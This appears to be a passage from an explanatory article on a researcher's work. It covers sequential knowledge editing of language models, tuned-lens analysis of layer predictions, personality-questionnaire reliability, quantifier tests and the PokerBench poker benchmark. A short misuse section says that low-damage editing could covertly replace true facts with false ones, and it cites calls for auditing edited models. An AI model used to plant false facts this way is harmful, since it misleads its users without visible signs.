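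Their remedy is to rescale every new value vector to a fixed length before changing the weights. They take this length from 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model, so it can't drift as edits accumulate. On Llama3-8B, with one edit per update, MEMIT's overall score fell to 60 or below after 400 edits without rescaling and after 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit's score fell that far after 4,000 edits without rescaling, but stayed above 60 to the end of the CounterFact run with it. The improvement did not seem to come from weaker edits, because MEMIT's score on separate single edits was slightly higher with rescaling (89.2) than without (88.5).

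The same paper has the most direct outside test of ENCORE. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3, ENCORE scored 92.0 on efficacy, 84.4 on paraphrase and 57.0 on neighborhood. Their harmonic mean is 74.5, very close to the 73.7 that Gupta's group had reported. The researchers then used ENCORE to make edits one at a time from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of real changes to Wikidata. ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits. By the end of the run, at 32,541 edits, its average score was 3.8%, compared with 63.5% when rescaling was added and nothing else changed.

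The WikiBigEdit run was a much harsher test than the one Gupta and colleagues set, because it changed the weights more than 32,000 times, while their batched edits changed them only 100 times. ENCORE did what Gupta and colleagues had claimed. But rescaling the value vectors was enough to rescue it, which suggests that the norm penalty had not eliminated the feedback loop.

### Editing as if all at once

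Another method from 2026 goes further and tries to make the order of edits irrelevant. A model still works after MEMIT inserts 10,000 facts in a single batch, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* derives an update that gives the same weights when the facts are inserted one by one. The method needs a running record of all the keys edited so far, stored in one fixed-size matrix, and it computes keys and values with the original model instead of the edited one.

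The paper also gives upper limits on how fast the weights can grow with each kind of editor:

- If an editor ignores its earlier edits, as MEMIT does, the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits.
- If it protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, the limit rises with the logarithm of that number.
- With the new method, the limit stays constant.

ENCORE's formula has no term for earlier edits. By the same argument, its penalty would make the limit rise more slowly, but still in proportion to the number of edits. These limits assume that the gap between the wanted and current outputs stays bounded. The feedback loop in *Norm Anchors* breaks that assumption, so growth can be exponential in practice even when a method's theoretical limit is linear.

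The researchers tested the method on 10,000 single edits. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate on CounterFact was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Between those two points, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.5% on sentiment and from 72.5% to 70.5% on MMLU, so the model still wears down, but very slowly. The norm of the matrix in layer 4 rose from 170 to 212, partly because the guarantee doesn't fully cover methods like MEMIT, in which a change to one layer alters the input to the next. The researchers adapted three editors, including EMMET, but did not include ENCORE in their main comparisons.

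*The Labyrinth and the Thread*, presented at ICML 2026, also proves an equivalence between one-time and sequential editing, starting from AlphaEdit, and questions whether editors need such complex regularization. This challenges the title of Gupta's paper, though not quite its findings. Norm growth may be a symptom of solving each edit separately, in which case a penalty on it would leave the cause in place. *More Edits, More Stable*, from the same conference, likewise attributes the stability of several recent editors to using information from past edits to calibrate later ones.

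### Which directions matter

The size of a matrix may not be the best measure of damage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split the matrices of Llama-3 into input-to-output directions and ranked them by how strongly each amplifies its input. When they kept only the strongest directions, making up 5% of the total strength, the model recovered about 63% of its original performance on language tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions did serious harm, while equally large changes to the weakest did almost none.

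They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. By the last round, the strongest directions had turned almost 90 degrees from their original positions, and the model had collapsed.

Their method, REVIVE, works with any editor that changes weights. It removes the part of each update that affects the strongest directions and applies the rest. After 10,000 edits, models with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their general performance. REVIVE also limited norm growth without penalizing size. In one layer of GPT-J, MEMIT alone raised the norm from 106 to 20,947, while MEMIT with REVIVE raised it to 163. This fits Gupta's observation that norm growth and damage occur together, but suggests that an update's direction matters as well as its size.

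Zhang and colleagues don't list ENCORE among their baselines, so it is hard to say whether it is better than their method. Both groups tested plain MEMIT by making 10,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3 in batches of 100, but Gupta and colleagues reported an efficacy of 96.5%, higher than ENCORE's 93.2%, while Zhang and colleagues reported 0.08%. The difference probably comes from settings such as λ, and it means that improvements over MEMIT in one paper can't be compared directly with those in another.

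### Misuse

A method that corrects thousands of facts without visible damage can also be used to replace true facts with false ones. In the ENCORE paper's impact statement, Gupta and colleagues write that efficient overwriting "raises concerns about malicious editing or the injection of wrong information". They weigh this risk against benefits such as updating a model quickly after a natural disaster, and call for more research on governance but don't propose a particular safeguard.

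Their main experiment shows that the concern is realistic, since all 10,000 CounterFact statements they inserted were false. Tampering on that scale with ROME or MEMIT would probably have ruined the model, and users would have noticed. ENCORE does much less damage, so users are less likely to notice the tampering. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* raises the same concern about its own method and recommends auditing edited models and tracking the source of each edit.

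## What has Gupta found about testing and interpreting language models?

Gupta's research found that a language model's early layers mostly favour common words, which later layers usually replace as the model takes in more context. Gupta's papers on testing models found that several tests did not measure what researchers wanted to know. The models tested are now years out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the same faults could affect tests of newer models.

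### Reading a prediction at each layer

The editing papers focused on the layers that store a fact. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) looked more broadly, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, at what a model would predict if it stopped at each layer in turn.

A transformer normally makes its prediction in a final step that turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied that step to the vectors from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. But early layers may encode information in a different form, which the final step can decode incorrectly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues showed that the logit lens gives some words systematically more probability than the final layer does. In two of the models they examined, the logit lens's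 top prediction in most layers was often the input token.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a correction. If h is the vector after some layer, Norm is the model's final rescaling and U is the matrix that produces the scores, then:

- Logit lens: U · Norm(h)
- Tuned lens: U · Norm(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own A and b, which are trained to make the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

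Gupta and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B passages from Wikipedia that broke off at random points, and used the tuned lens to record the top-ranked token at every layer. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia's text. In Pythia, one of these ten was the top prediction more than 75% of the time after the first layer, but only about 33% of the time after the last. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 57% and 30%.

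Most of the early predictions changed by the final layer. The final prediction was different in almost 80% of cases when the top prediction at Pythia's first layer was one of the ten most common tokens, and nearly every time when it was a token outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues called this pattern "Guess-then-Refine". They argued that a common word is the best available guess in the first layers, which have gathered little context and come before the middle layers that hold most factual knowledge.

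### Are the guesses real?

The guesses might come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The logit lens shows the opposite pattern, ranking rare tokens highest in the early layers. The tuned lens also learns mostly from common tokens, because the measure of closeness used in its training gives them more weight.

Gupta and colleagues replied that the lenses for later layers are trained the same way but favour common tokens less heavily. They also found that the tuned lens's probability for each token, averaged over many passages, matched the final layer's. But a lens that ignored the passage and always gave each token its overall frequency would also pass this check.

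Their best evidence comes from retraining the lens with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. If the lens had only been filling gaps with words it saw often in training, "the" should have nearly disappeared, but it was still the second most frequent top prediction in Pythia's early layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens created the whole pattern, although they reported the test for only one word.

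### Easy and hard predictions

In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached it closer to layer 20. This could mean that grammatical words need less computation, but common words top the early rankings whatever the final prediction is, so some of the early matches must be coincidental.

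Gupta and colleagues therefore turned to facts, using prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", where the answer is "New York City". For facts that the models recalled correctly, one-token answers first reached the top rank at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer reached it at about layer 25 in both. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. This makes sense because "City" is easy to predict once the model has produced "New York". When the models recalled a wrong fact, however, the first token of a longer answer did not take more layers than a one-token answer.

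On multiple-choice questions, the models first narrowed the candidates to the valid options and then chose among them. The letters A to D rose into the top ranks within the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing until the end. On film reviews, Pythia favoured "positive" by default up to the last layer. Gupta and colleagues checked for these two stages with activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. The layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options on top marked the boundary between the stages well in three models but not in Llama-3-8B, where "neutral" stayed near the top for film reviews even though it wasn't an option.

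These results matter for "early exit", which saves computation by stopping once a prediction looks settled. Gupta and colleagues warned that a model might stop while its prediction was still a guess and produce too many common words. Newer models seem to leave even less room for early exit. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) reports that most token predictions in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B settle near the last layers. It also cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that the share of tokens whose predictions are still changing in late layers correlates with a model's accuracy. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) also uses changes across layers to measure a model's reasoning effort.

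*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, found that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less than those in the first. Both findings can still be true, because a small contribution can be enough to choose between two close candidates. The specific layer numbers probably don't generalise. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the layers that matter depend on the task, the model and even how researchers score the answers.

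### Personality questionnaires

In 2022 and 2023, several groups gave language models personality questionnaires written for people and reported the scores as the models' personalities. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) asked whether the answers were stable enough to justify this.

They gave 300 statements to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models, 60 for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used three wordings from earlier studies. One had lettered options from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate", another had numbered options from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and the third asked for a score from 1 to 5. They then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. Studies of people have found that these changes make no difference.

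Suppose a model tends to choose the first option, whatever the statement. For "I am the life of the party", it would score 5 for extroversion if the list starts with "Very Accurate" but 1 if it starts with "Very Inaccurate". Rewording could also change the score. For example, the model might pick the second option from a lettered list (a score of 4) but the middle one from a numbered list (a score of 3).

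In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), Song, Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, chose "Very Accurate" for 98.9% of statements. Its openness score was 3.38, close to the human average of 3.44, because that answer scores 5 for "You love to daydream" and 1 for "You dislike changes". When they reversed the order of the options, the score became 2.62. The two scores add up to 6, which is what would happen if the model chose the first option both times.

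ChatGPT's answers were less crude, but its scores still depended heavily on the version of the test:

| Version | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extroversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Numbered options | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| Lettered, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
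| Numbered, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| Score, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

The scores differ more between rows than between columns, so they reflect the question format more than any trait. When the lettered options were reversed, ChatGPT scored about 4 on everything, with very little variation between statements. Gupta and colleagues ran 30 comparisons between versions for each model. The differences were statistically significant in 29 comparisons for ChatGPT, 26 for Llama-2-13B, 24 for Llama-2-7B and 19 for Llama-2-70B.

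An earlier paper by Safdari and colleagues judged such tests reliable after prompting one model, PaLM, to answer in the roles of many different characters. Gupta and colleagues objected that this was like testing one person pretending to be a whole population. They did not offer a better test, and they could not test PaLM or GPT-4 because both declined to answer the questionnaires.

Later researchers have disagreed about whether personality tests are reliable for language models. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, found that models answered a Big Five questionnaire reasonably consistently, but also that specific instructions could make them represent different personalities. Consistent answers would not settle the matter, because a model might not behave as it describes itself. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent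 Personality?* (2024) raises that doubt and proposes a test designed for language models. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers against six defining characteristics of personality and found that they fully met none.

### "Most" and "few"

While at JPMorgan, Gupta also re-examined a surprising result about quantifiers, words such as "most" and "few". Michaelov and Bergen had reported in 2022 that larger models understood "few" less well than smaller ones. This would be a case of inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models grow.

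Their test used 960 sentences, such as "Most postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry oil". A model passed on "most" if it gave "mail" a higher probability than "oil", and passed on "few" if it did the reverse. In *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Gupta (2023) removed the quantifiers and recalculated the scores. The results looked almost identical. The test had therefore measured how strongly models associate words such as "postmen" and "mail", and larger models had done worse on "few" because they had learned these associations better.

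Gupta then devised two other tests, using the probabilities that Michaelov and Bergen had released for models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Both tests keep the last word fixed, so they don't depend on whether "oil" is a good opposite for "mail".

One compares the two kinds of quantifier. "Mail" should be less probable after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry", and "oil" should be more probable. Larger models did better, but the best score, from the largest GPT-3 model, was only about 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

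The other compares each quantifier with no quantifier. Adding "few" should make "mail" less probable, and larger models were better at this. Adding "most" should make "mail" more probable, and larger models were worse at this, so Gupta found inverse scaling for "most" instead of "few". This result is open to doubt because "postmen carry mail" is already a general claim. It isn't obvious that "most" should strengthen it, so a model that understands "most" could still fail the test.

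More broadly, Gupta acknowledged that both tests rely on the assumption that a model's understanding shows up in the probability it assigns to the next word. People also tend to expect the typical word whatever the quantifier, and models had kept improving at other language tasks despite low scores on these tests. Gupta concluded that quantifiers might not be a very good test of language understanding.

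### Poker

In *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) addressed whether a quick test could predict a model's success in real poker games. Poker involves so much luck that comparing two players takes tens of thousands of hands, which is slow when researchers want to check a model repeatedly during training. As a substitute, they offered a set of 11,000 decisions from six-player Texas hold'em, with 1,000 from before any shared cards are on the table and 10,000 from later in the hand.

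The correct answers come from solvers, programs that calculate a strategy no opponent can exploit. Such a strategy often mixes actions at random, so the researchers kept only situations where one action has a probability above 50%. They also balanced the correct actions, because in ordinary play a model that always folded would be right nearly 90% of the time.

GPT-4 chose the correct action, including the size of any bet, in 53.55% of cases. ChatGPT did so in 29.96% and Llama-3-8B in 26.02%. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B on 110,000 other decisions, which raised its score to 78.26%.

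They tested whether the scores predicted winnings by having three versions of this model, taken from different points in its training, play each other for 50,000 hands per pair. The versions had scored 58.62%, 65.96% and 78.26%, and the higher-scoring version won every match. The best version beat the worst by 50.88 big blinds per hundred hands. A big blind is the minimum bet, and a margin of 5 to 9 is exceptional among human players.

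But the best version then lost to GPT-4 by 22.20 big blinds per hundred hands. They played only 1,000 hands, so the margin is unreliable, but the records suggest two reasons for the loss. First, GPT-4 often made a "donk bet", a bet into the player who had raised before the shared cards appeared. Good players rarely make this bet, so the training data had few examples of it. GPT-4 made it in 15 of the 60 hands where it had the chance and won all 15. Second, the trained model folded too often, perhaps partly because it had learned from six-player situations but these matches had only two players.

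Zhuang and colleagues explained that the benchmark measures how closely a model follows an unexploitable strategy, while a match also rewards exploiting an opponent's mistakes. The scores therefore ranked versions of one model well but did not reliably rank different models. They also took the loss as a sign that training on correct answers is not enough to make a model adapt to unusual opponents.

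### Views on the future of AI

Gupta does not appear to have published a talk, post or interview about AI's future or its risks. Gupta's home page mentions recent "musings" about "predicting the future", but it contains no predictions, and it is unclear whether the musings concern AI. The only talks listed on Gupta's CV are the Carnegie Mellon course lectures.
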